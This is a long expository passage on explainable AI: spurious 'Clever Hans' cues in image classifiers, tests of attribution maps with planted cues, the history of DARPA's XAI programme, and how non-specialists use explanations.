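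In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a similar case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of many small patches. Both recognised horses accurately. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tag was distinctive of horse pictures.

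The researchers then altered the photographs. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell sharply, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse". These experiments are much stronger evidence than the map alone that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. The benchmark's accuracy scores could not have exposed the problem, because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs.

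Reading maps one at a time takes too long for a whole data set, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps. The program computes a map for every image of a class and links maps that resemble each other. If $W$ is the table of link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal table with each map's total, the number of groups can be read from the eigenvalues of

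$$L = D - W$$

For example, if four maps form two separate pairs with links of strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group. Real maps rarely separate so cleanly, so the analyst looks for a large jump after the first few small eigenvalues, then inspects the groups.

SpRAy found four groups of maps for the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" class. One group highlighted the horse and rider, two highlighted the tag (one in upright photographs, the other in wide ones), and one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The hurdles are context, like the snow, and whether relying on them is a fault depends on where the horses the classifier has to recognise will be photographed.

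SpRAy also found a problem in the deep network, whose maps for horses had looked sensible. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded their borders. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly uniform blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding method changed the network's output considerably. So maps can reveal a cue that nobody suspects, at least if a program first sorts them into groups.

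Spurious cues are particularly worrying in medicine. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied explanation methods to networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. The explanations pointed to confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and the networks failed when tested in new hospitals. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, DeGrave and colleagues also used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images.

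DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers assembled the training data, which they call a nearly ideal situation for learning shortcuts. If the positive films come from one group of hospitals and the negative films from another, for example, any difference in equipment or labelling predicts the diagnosis. They also warn that a model can pass a test on external data without using medically relevant signs, because films from another hospital might contain the same shortcut.

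An attribution map can look sensible even when the data is biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying them. Their LRP maps highlighted areas that radiologists had also marked as potentially important, but their experiments still indicated bias in the data.

The problem extends to models that learn without labels. These models have no class score, but a program can explain another output, such as a number indicating how unusual an image is. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared maps explaining this kind of output with annotations of the abnormal pixels. Every model in the study sometimes relied on the wrong pixels, and the models did so in different ways. Combining several models reduced this reliance and improved the results, which suggests that the mismatches were real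 weaknesses in the models and not just errors in the maps.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used extensions of LRP and found that such effects are widespread in unsupervised models. These models often supply the features for many later applications, so a hospital that trains a small classifier on top of one may inherit a dependence on an irrelevant cue that its own training data would never have produced. The hospital can check for this as with the horse tag, by altering the suspected cue in its own images and recording the final score.

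### Testing with planted cues

To measure how often attribution maps miss a cue, researchers plant cues in the training data so that they know what the map should show. Published discoveries aren't enough because they include only the cues that researchers found.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this for hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They then measured each network's dependence on its cue with a spurious score. If $j$ is the class that had the cue, the score is

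$$P\big(\text{label of } x \text{ with cue} = j \;\big|\; \text{label of } x \text{ without cue} \neq j\big)$$

A score of 0.9 means that adding the cue makes the network classify nine out of ten images from other classes as class $j$. The researchers counted a network as dependent if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if its scores for all three cues and all classes were below 0.1.

They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. For each image containing the cue, they compared the map with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the averages for bone age:

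| Method | Tag, dependent network | Tag, normal network | Blur, dependent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps usually marked the tag when the network depended on it (first column), but they also often marked it when the network did not (second column). For dog breeds, plain gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal network (0.76) than for the dependent one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test whether the network relies on it, but not proof that it does.

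The maps did much worse with blur, where the similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. However, an appendix to the paper gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison in the bone age task, without explaining the difference. The size of the gap between tag and blur is therefore uncertain.

In practice, someone looking for an unknown cue may only have images without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of dependent and normal networks for ordinary images. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. Yet for the tag, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. That is weak by their own rule, so the maps did differ. But the tag may not have caused the difference, since the maps of two normal networks trained from different random starting weights might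 differ just as much.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised SSIM as a measure for this purpose. In an artificial test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, barely below the 1.000 of perfect maps. The researchers replaced SSIM with a second classifier that predicts from a map whether the network behind it depends on a spurious cue. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 dependent and 100 normal networks. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 30.

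It was right for 72% to 83% of integrated gradients maps on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, and for about 99% or more on 3dshapes, a similar collection in colour. Guessing would give 50%. On 3dshapes it was at least 98% accurate even for images that contained no cue and belonged to classes unconnected with the cue. People could see no obvious difference in those maps.

Maps can therefore contain information about a cue that isn't in the image, but this is of limited use to someone with a single finished network. The second classifier needed maps from 140 networks that were all trained with the same type of cue and whose dependence on it was already known, so someone has to think of the cue before they can prepare the classifier.

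Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could find the cues. They showed 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, the predictions of dog breed classifiers. Some participants also saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept defined by example images. The researchers told half the participants about possible spurious cues. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

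| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Dependent model, no warning | Dependent model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

This design has the control group and the normal model that the husky experiment lacked. Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the dependent model. With a warning, only the TCAV group did, and TCAV requires the user to name the concept being tested. The maps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the dependent model one point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated both the same. But their rating of 3 for the dependent model is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might well use a model with that rating.

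### Cues without a location

Blur is difficult for attribution maps because it is a relation between neighbouring pixels, repeated over a large area. Take a single row of pixels $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a classifier whose score for one class rises as the row becomes less sharp:

$$f = -\sum_i (x_{i+1} - x_i)^2$$

Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 2\,(x_{i-1} + x_{i+1} - 2x_i)$$

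For the pixel values 0, 0, 1, 1, the gradients are 0, 2, −2 and 0. The map marks the two pixels on either side of the edge and leaves the other two blank. On a hand X-ray, such a map would trace the outlines of the bones, and a doctor might conclude that the classifier was examining them. The map shows the gradient accurately, but the doctor would probably not guess from it that the classifier measures sharpness.

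The low similarities for blur may come partly from Adebayo and colleagues' ideal map, which marks the whole blurred background. A network that measures sharpness would have large gradients at the remaining edges in the background and small ones elsewhere, so even a faithful gradient map would match the ideal map poorly.

When a classifier relies on tint, as with the sepia photographs, the cue is spread over the whole image, so an attribution map has no region to highlight.

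Testing the suspected property directly works better. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can separate the COVID-19 films in a data set from the others, the data contain a shortcut. The AUC measures this separation. It is the probability that a random positive film gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 means no separation. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

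These detectors show that a data set contains a shortcut, but not whether a particular classifier uses it. To test that, one can slightly blur or sharpen all the test films and check whether the classifier's scores change.

### Similar predictions, different maps

A classifier may have a fault even if a map reveals none in another classifier with the same accuracy, as the horse photographs showed. Re Depaolini and Hasson studied this systematically in April 2026 with the six image-authenticity networks they also used to test LIME's fit. They trained ten versions of each architecture using 1,367 images with ratings from 25 people, and the predictions' average correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63.

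Versions of the same architecture mostly gave similar explanations. Average correlations were between 0.78 and 0.99 for their Grad-CAM maps and between 0.76 and 0.88 for their LIME maps. These figures overstate how stable the explanations would be for fully retrained networks, because the researchers kept the feature-extracting layers fixed and retrained only the last few layers.

Maps from different architectures agreed much less. The correlations between their Grad-CAM maps were low to moderate on average. Maps made by covering small squares of the image had correlations near zero, except for the closely related VGG16 and VGG19, at 0.35. Agreement across architectures also varied by image, from good to almost none.

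Networks can reach similar predictions in different ways, and faithful maps should then differ, so the disagreement doesn't mean that the maps are wrong. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude only that a successful model's map is weak evidence about the cues people use. Similarly, checks made on one classifier may not hold for a newer one of equal accuracy that replaces it.

The study also found a wrong cue without using maps. People's ratings of authenticity had a correlation of 0.84 with their ratings of image quality, so a network could do well by judging quality alone. The researchers calculated how well each network predicted authenticity after removing the part that quality explained. The remaining correlation was near zero for VGG16 and VGG19 (0.01 and 0.03) and 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four. Yet the Grad-CAM maps of the two VGG networks were among the most consistent, at 0.99, so consistency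 in a network's maps does not show that it has learned to predict the right thing.

### From a map to a confirmed dependence

The first step in checking a hospital's pneumonia classifier for spurious cues is to compute maps for many films, including ones the classifier labelled correctly, and sort them into groups as SpRAy does. Trying more than one segmentation helps, as it did with the identification codes on scanned documents. To confirm a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise using maps that come from images containing the cue and that explain the class associated with it.

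If one group of maps highlights a metal marker in the corner of the film, the next step is to make a testable prediction, such as "adding this marker raises the pneumonia score". The corner could also be highlighted because the method highlights any sharp edge, or because the classifier uses the corner to correct for exposure, as with a suppressor variable.

The hospital then removes the marker from films that have it and adds it to films that don't. It should also make a control alteration, such as adding a plain patch of the same size, because any unfamiliar object might disturb the classifier. Suppose 200 films have no marker and the classifier labels none of them "pneumonia". If adding the marker changes 120 labels and adding the plain patch changes six, the spurious score is 0.60, compared with 0.03 for the control. That is good evidence that the classifier depends on the marker. If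 removing the marker from other films changes few labels, the marker is enough to produce the label in many films but is seldom necessary for it.

Changes in score matter as well as changes in label. A marker that raises the predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.10 to 0.45 leaves the label unchanged, but it could change the label in a film with slightly stronger signs of disease.

Retraining has to use films in which the marker does not predict the diagnosis. The hospital could crop the marker out of every film, add it equally often to films with and without pneumonia, or collect new films in which the two are unrelated. Adding more films like the original ones may not help. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes this point about shortcut learning in general and recommends checking the data for such problems before training.

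The retest repeats the alterations on the new classifier. It should also measure accuracy on films where the cue and the diagnosis disagree, the equivalent of huskies in snow and wolves on grass. Accuracy on the original test set is a poor guide, because removing a useful shortcut can lower it. Ribeiro and colleagues found this with two classifiers that sorted texts into "atheism" and "Christianity". Removing many misleading words from the training data lowered accuracy on the original test set from 94.0% to 88.6%, but raised it from 57.3% to 69.0% on a new collection of web pages.

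The new classifier also needs new attribution maps, because it may learn to rely on the next easiest cue, such as the patient's position, once the marker no longer predicts pneumonia. The image alterations designed to test for reliance on the marker would not reveal this.

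## The DARPA explainable AI programme, 2015 to 2021

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA paid twelve research teams to study how AI systems could explain their decisions to the people who use them. Eleven teams built such systems and tested them on users, and one studied the psychology of explanation. The programme, known as XAI, covered image classifiers along with video, text, strategy games and simulated drones.

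Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model. DARPA also wanted to know whether explanations help people do their jobs. A faithful explanation may not help, for example if the user can't interpret it.

### What DARPA wanted

David Gunning, who created the programme and managed it until 2019, described two intended users in his slides for prospective applicants, dated 11 August 2016. One is an intelligence analyst who searches large collections of images, video and text. The system flags an item, such as two trucks loading, and explains why. The analyst then decides whether to pursue it or dismiss it as a false alarm. The other is an operator who sends autonomous aircraft on missions. The system explains its behaviour after each mission, and the operator decides which future missions to delegate to it.

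DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the user as an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. For the programme's second phase, DARPA planned to choose test subjects with average expertise in the problem at hand.

The programme's stated goal was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust is different from high trust. Suppose an analyst receives 100 recommendations, 70 of them right. If one explanation leads the analyst to accept them all, 70 decisions are correct. If another leads the analyst to accept 65 of the right recommendations and only five of the wrong ones, 90 decisions are correct (65 acceptances and 25 rejections). The first explanation might score higher on a questionnaire about trust, although the second is far more useful.

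Gunning's slides therefore list several measures of an explanation. Users would rate its clarity and usefulness. They would also predict what the system would do next, to test their mental model of how it works. Evaluators would measure whether users made better decisions and trusted the system appropriately. Helping users find and correct the system's errors counted as "extra credit".

The programme also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A chart in the slides plotted existing techniques by these two qualities, but its explainability axis was labelled "notional", so the positions illustrated the assumption and were not measurements. DARPA hoped to give developers more choices between the extremes, including more explainable deep networks and more accurate interpretable models.

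### Teams, timetable and money

In a retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) say that DARPA formulated the programme in 2015. DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and possible approaches, and issued its call for proposals, DARPA-BAA-16-53, in August 2016. Work began in May 2017. The original schedule had 18 months of demonstrations on problems the teams chose, followed by 30 months of comparative tests.

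Gunning's November 2017 programme update lists the eleven teams that built explainable systems. Most were partnerships, but the table gives only the lead organisation for each.

| Lead organisation | Approach | Test area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Deep networks that produce explanations | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal models learned by experimenting on a network | Both |
| UCLA | Deep networks combined with graphs of parts and formal logic | Both |
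| Oregon State | Adaptive programs that use deep learning | Autonomy |
| PARC | Deep networks combined with a model of human cognition | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Explainable reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Deep networks with attention | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Deep networks with labelled neurons and heatmaps | Data analytics |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic | Data analytics |
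| Texas A&M | Simple models that imitate deep networks | Data analytics |
| Rutgers | Explanation by selected examples | Data analytics |

The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) studied the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the programme.

DARPA's budget documents give the programme's cost for part of this period. The *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* of February 2018 lists $11.1 million for fiscal year 2017. The *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* of March 2019 lists $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, which brings the total for the first three years to about $47 million. DARPA requested another $26.1 million for 2020, but requests aren't a reliable guide to spending. In the 2018 document, DARPA had requested $22.0 million for 2019, about $3 million more than the 2019 document lists for that year.

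The forecast in the slides was between $800,000 and $2 million a year for each development team. Charles River Analytics put the value of its four-year contract at close to $8 million, or nearly $2 million a year, which is at the top of that range.

### Three technical routes, and where LIME belongs

DARPA expected teams to take one of three routes. *Deep explanation* modifies a deep network so that it learns features people can understand or produces an explanation along with its prediction. Researchers who build *interpretable models* start with a structure that people can follow, such as the probabilistic logic the UT Dallas team used. *Model induction* treats a trained model as a black box, experiments on it and infers a simpler model that approximates it.

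LIME is a form of model induction. It experiments with altered copies of a photograph and uses a linear surrogate as the simpler model. TREPAN, the 1996 algorithm that imitates a network with a decision tree, is another. The programme produced neither. Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016, the year before the teams started work, and Gunning and colleagues mention it as one of the ideas emerging while DARPA was planning the programme.

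The Texas A&M team's method, called mimic learning, is similar to LIME. A deep network makes the predictions, and a shallow model trained to imitate it provides the explanations.

Charles River Analytics also experimented on trained networks but fitted a causal model, which represents how changes in one factor affect others. The interface presented this model to the user as a narrative. One of the team's planned test problems was detecting pedestrians in images. In principle, a causal model can represent interactions that LIME's linear surrogate misses, such as a wolf score that depends on the animal only when snow is visible. But such a model takes more experiments to fit and is harder to read.

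### Explaining with chosen examples

The Rutgers team used Bayesian teaching, which explains a prediction with examples instead of a map. A slide in the 2017 update shows how this would work for a classifier that labels a face "angry". The user sees some faces that the classifier rates as similar and others that it rates as dissimilar.

To choose the examples, the program needs a model of how a person learns from them. If $h$ is what the user should learn about the classifier, and $D$ is a possible set of examples with the classifier's labels, a learner who sees $D$ believes $h$ with probability

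$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

where $h'$ runs over all the explanations that the learner is considering. The program favours sets for which this probability is high.

Suppose the classifier calls a face angry if the brow is lowered, and the user thinks the rule is equally likely to be a lowered brow or an open mouth. An angry face with both features fits both rules, so the user's belief in the brow rule stays at 0.5. An angry face with a lowered brow and a closed mouth fits only the brow rule, so the belief rises to 1. The program would choose the second face, even if the first looks more typically angry.

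Examples can convey properties that attribution maps miss because they have no specific location in the image. For the classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", the program could show the same photograph with and without the tint, along with the different label for each version. But the method depends on its model of the learner. If the user never thinks of tint as a possible rule, even well-chosen examples may not help.

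Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, summarise two sets of experiments by the Rutgers team. With unfamiliar images, explanations made people's reasoning about the model more accurate. With familiar kinds of images, they helped people judge when to trust its predictions. These results address the programme's goal more directly than satisfaction ratings would, but the summary doesn't give the size of either effect. Familiar images are also an easy test of trust because people can often see whether a label is right, while an analyst needs the most help with images that are hard to judge.

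### Naming a network's neurons

Raytheon BBN's team built a system that answers questions about images. It included researchers at MIT who worked on *network dissection*, a method for finding out which concepts the individual units of a network respond to. The method compares the area where a unit responds strongly with the area that people have labelled with a concept, such as "lamp". If $M$ is the set of pixels where the unit responds and $L$ is the set of pixels with the label, a standard measure of their overlap is the Jaccard index, which for image areas is usually called intersection over union:

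$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

For instance, if a unit responds to 300 pixels, lamps cover 400, and the two areas share 200, the ratio is 200/500 = 0.4. The program repeats the comparison over many images and concepts and names the unit after the best-matching concept.

The 2017 update shows names for several units in the fifth layer of AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton designed, after it was trained on pictures of places. It also shows an "audit trail", which traces the most strongly active path through the network to a particular output, so that a user could read the path as a chain of named concepts.

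Both steps need checking before they can count as an explanation. The method can name only concepts that someone has labelled, so a unit that responds to a scanner mark may be named after something that often appears near such marks. A strongly active unit is also not necessarily the one that matters most to the prediction, as Zeiler and Fergus found with the text on a car. One could test the audit trail by switching off the named units and recording how far the score falls.

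The team also listed Grad-CAM among its techniques. Two of Grad-CAM's authors, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, were team members, but the first version of their paper appeared in 2016, before the programme's research began. Kate Saenko, a co-author of RISE, belonged to the Berkeley team, but that doesn't show that DARPA paid for RISE.

### Heatmaps with sentences

Several teams trained networks to explain their predictions in words. In an example from the 2017 update, a convolutional network processes a photograph of a bird, and a second network produces a sentence one word at a time. The sentence gives the bird's black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown as the reasons for the label "Downy Woodpecker".

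Gunning and colleagues list combining heatmaps with text among the programme's approaches. A heatmap can mark the crown but can't show whether its colour or its shape mattered. Text can add that detail by naming the colour.

The sentence may describe the bird well without giving the reason for the label. A network trained on human descriptions of woodpeckers learns which sentences people write about them. It could identify the bird from the bark behind it and still mention the red spot. Even if the heatmap highlights the crown, it can't show on its own whether the label depends on the spot. Someone would have to remove or recolour the spot and see whether the score for "Downy Woodpecker" falls.

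The Berkeley team distinguished reflexive explanations, which arise directly from the model, from rational explanations, which take the user's beliefs into account. If a birdwatcher suspects a different woodpecker from the one the model named, a rational explanation could concentrate on what separates the two species. But choosing what to tell a particular user adds another step between the network's calculation and the written explanation, and that step also needs testing.

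The Raytheon BBN team planned to combine four kinds of explanation: statements in words, visualisations of the data, similar cases, and reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Attribution maps rarely explain why the alternatives were rejected, as LIME's maps of the guitar photograph showed.

### A psychological model

The IHMC team, led by Robert Hoffman, had to summarise psychological theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model, and check the model's predictions against the other teams' results. Before running an experiment, a developer could have given such a model a proposed heatmap and a description of the user, and it would have predicted how much the heatmap would help.

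For some time, DARPA expected this to work. In its February 2018 budget document, it planned for the team to deliver the model in 2019 and demonstrate that it could predict how well explanations perform. A year later, DARPA planned for the model to show an "increased ability" to do so in 2020. According to Gunning and colleagues, computational models turned out to be "a bridge too far". The team produced descriptive models instead.

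In the 2017 update's version, an explanation revises the user's mental model of the system. A better mental model improves the user's performance and enables appropriate use of the system. The user's initial trust or mistrust should also give way to appropriate trust.

This model shows where an explanation can fail, though it can't predict the explanation's effect. Researchers can test each stage separately. They can check the explanation against a list of desirable qualities, ask users how satisfied they are with it, measure users' mental models with a comprehension test, and measure their performance on a task. A satisfaction score alone would miss problems at the later stages. If users like a heatmap but can't predict the classifier's next mistake, the problem is in their mental model. If they can predict its mistakes but still make poor decisions, they may lack the time or authority to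 act on what they know.

### From common problems to separate studies

DARPA originally planned to compare the teams' systems on common problems. The Naval Research Laboratory was to define a set of problems in each area and test existing machine learning techniques on them to set a baseline. Candidate problems included answering questions about images, recognising activities in video, playing strategy games and controlling vehicles.

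The programme dropped this plan because, according to Gunning and colleagues, it "quickly became clear" that exploring various approaches across many kinds of problem would be more valuable. But the budget document of March 2019, nearly two years after work began, still included plans for tests on "government-selected" problems in 2020.

The change was reasonable because a single task could have favoured the systems that happened to fit it. A problem that suits a heatmap may not suit a causal narrative about a drone. But using different tasks also made the results hard to compare. If Bayesian teaching helps people judge labels for faces, and another team's heatmaps help people answer questions about photographs, the two studies don't show which method is better. The programme therefore couldn't rank its three technical routes by how much they helped users.

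The laboratory instead developed an explanation scoring system to assess how well each team had designed its user studies. Eric Vorm led this work. The system covered the task, the subject area, the explanations and their interface, the choice of users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. A high score means that a study was well designed, so a rigorous experiment could score very well even if it found that the explanations had no benefit.

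About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for example on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Recruiting participants online makes large studies affordable, and these participants may know enough for studies that use everyday photographs. Their results may not apply to the analysts and operators for whom DARPA started the programme, because an analyst knows the subject, uses the same system every day and bears the consequences of a mistake. The total of 12,700 also combines studies of different systems and tasks, so each conclusion rests on a smaller sample.

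### What the managers concluded

In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues conclude that there is no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. A doctor, for example, would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board. Gunning and colleagues think a system that automatically adapts to such a range of users was well beyond the state of the art in 2021. This emphasis on differences between users was a change from 2016, when DARPA told applicants that explanations need not be tailored to the user's expertise.

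A more surprising conclusion is that explainability can improve a model's performance, although the programme had started from the assumption that the two conflict. The proposed reason is that learning to explain gives a network additional information during training. In a simple version, the network minimises the sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

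The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises explanations that differ from those in the training data, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. The second term can lead the network to learn features that detect details mentioned in the explanations, such as the red spot on a woodpecker's crown.

If this is how explanations help, the improvement comes from the extra training data and may not require the finished system to explain anything. Human explanations cost money to collect, so a fair comparison would require spending the same amount on more labelled photographs for an ordinary classifier. Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may not occur in all cases and that researchers still have to work out when it does.

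They also highlight the Berkeley team's finding that users trusted a system that could take their advice more than one that only gave explanations. They call the result "intriguing" and expect users to prefer systems they can quickly correct. In 2016, the programme had offered only extra credit for helping users to correct errors.

Higher trust was not the programme's goal, though. People may trust a system more because it follows their advice, even when the advice is wrong. If a doctor tells a pneumonia classifier to ignore the corner of an X-ray, and the classifier needs the corner to correct for exposure, its predictions could get worse while the doctor's trust rises. A test of advisable systems should therefore measure the accuracy of the joint decisions, including when the user gives bad advice.

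The retrospective also reports that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with specialists in human-computer interaction or experimental psychology, and that evaluating an explanation often required several kinds of measurement.

These are the conclusions of people who ran or evaluated the programme. Gunning and Matt Turek managed it in succession, Vorm led the evaluation, and the fourth author, Yunyan Wang, provided technical support to DARPA as a contractor. David Aha was leading the evaluation when he wrote the 2019 article with Gunning. They knew the work well but had an interest in its success. The retrospective describes itself as an editorial that analysed no new data, and it doesn't combine the user studies to estimate how often explanations helped or by how much.

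Its claim that the programme was a catalyst for research outside DARPA is also hard to test. The programme funded a lot of work, but LIME, Grad-CAM and the first saliency maps for deep networks all appeared before the teams started. Interest in explaining such networks would probably have kept growing without the programme.

### What the programme left behind

DARPA had planned from the beginning for teams to contribute their prototypes to an open-source toolkit. This became the Explainable AI Toolkit, or XAITK, a public website that collects the teams' software, papers and reports, along with lessons from the programme. Gunning and colleagues intended it for anyone who has to check how an AI system performs before using it in practice. Such a collection makes experiments easier to repeat, but software written for one study usually needs more work before an analyst can rely on it.

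Researchers in the programme also put some of the techniques to other uses. One project used network dissection in a system that learns, with a person's help, to recognise a new class from a single example. Another built an interactive tool for inspecting poisoned training data, which someone has altered so that a model learns a hidden fault. The tool's users would be people who develop or check models, rather than the analysts and operators the programme originally planned for.

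In its 2018 budget document, DARPA described a second programme, Assured Autonomy, as "an outgrowth" of XAI. It started while XAI was still running, with $15.7 million for fiscal year 2018. It aimed to guarantee that autonomous systems with learned components stay within safety limits, using formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a certain property), simulation and continuous monitoring. With such a guarantee, an operator could rely on a drone to stay out of forbidden airspace without understanding why it turned left.

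*XAI* (2022), a notice from the Defense Department's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, summarises the project and names Turek as its lead. The notice is evidence that the office was still interested in XAI after the programme ended, but not that any of the military systems it tests used the programme's explanations.

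## What people without technical training learn from these explanations

People usually find attribution maps clear and useful. The maps sometimes help them predict what a classifier will do, particularly when it relies on something large and easy to name, such as snow. The maps are much less helpful for noticing wrong labels. Most of the evidence comes from crowd workers, who complete short online tasks for pay, and from doctors reading scans.

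### Four outcomes that studies often merge

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" and an attribution map highlights the snow. Someone who sees the map may feel that they understand the classifier, which researchers measure by asking them to rate their understanding. They may also be able to predict its labels for new photographs, or notice that a particular label is wrong. Finally, they may rely on the classifier appropriately, following it when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong.

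Predicting a classifier's output and judging whether it is correct are separate skills. Someone who has learned that the classifier responds to snow can predict that it will label every snowy photograph "wolf", even if they can't tell a wolf from a husky. A dog breeder can spot a wrong label without looking at the attribution map.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experiments measure people's use of AI advice, lists over-reliance and under-reliance among the measures. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Both affect the quality of the final decisions. If the model is right with probability $p$, and a person accepts a share $a_R$ of its right outputs and a share $a_W$ of its wrong ones, their share of correct judgements is

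$$A = p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

Accepting everything gives a share of $p$. Judging each output separately is therefore better only if

$$\frac{1-a_W}{1-a_R} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, a person reviewing its outputs will make better decisions than someone who accepts every output only if they are more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. An explanation that makes people slightly better at spotting errors can therefore still lead to worse decisions than accepting every output, and this is harder to avoid when the model is more accurate.

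The results also depend on who is viewing the explanation. Lay users have no training in machine learning and often know little about the subject of the images. Domain experts such as radiologists know the subject but usually not how classifiers work. Developers know how classifiers fail and can retrain them. The students who noticed the snow in the husky and wolf experiment had all taken a machine learning course, so lay users and domain experts may not do as well.

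### From a faithful map to justified trust

The case for showing attribution maps to non-specialists rests on four premises:

1. The map is faithful to the classifier.
2. The viewer reads the map correctly.
3. The viewer knows which evidence is legitimate for the task.
4. The viewer adjusts their reliance on the classifier accordingly.

If all four conditions hold, the viewer's trust or distrust is justified. Faithfulness tests cover only the first. The second fails if the map highlights a dog's ear and the viewer assumes the ear's shape mattered when the classifier used the colour of its fur. The third fails if a viewer correctly sees that the classifier used the ear but doesn't know whether ears distinguish the two breeds. The fourth fails if a doctor sees that a diagnosis depends on something irrelevant and accepts it anyway.

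Some evaluations assume the last three premises instead of testing them. In one simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a random quarter of the words in a set of product reviews untrustworthy. Their simulated users recognised every such word in an explanation and rejected a prediction if LIME's surrogate gave a different answer without those words. LIME did better than the other methods they tried. This is evidence about LIME's output, but it doesn't show how real people would use it.

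### LIME's crowd workers

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had a basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. The workers compared two classifiers that sorted texts into "atheism" and "Christianity". The researchers had removed many misleading words from the training data for one of them. The other relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. It did better on the original test data but classified only 57.3% of the new web pages correctly, compared with 69.0% for the classifier trained without those misleading words.

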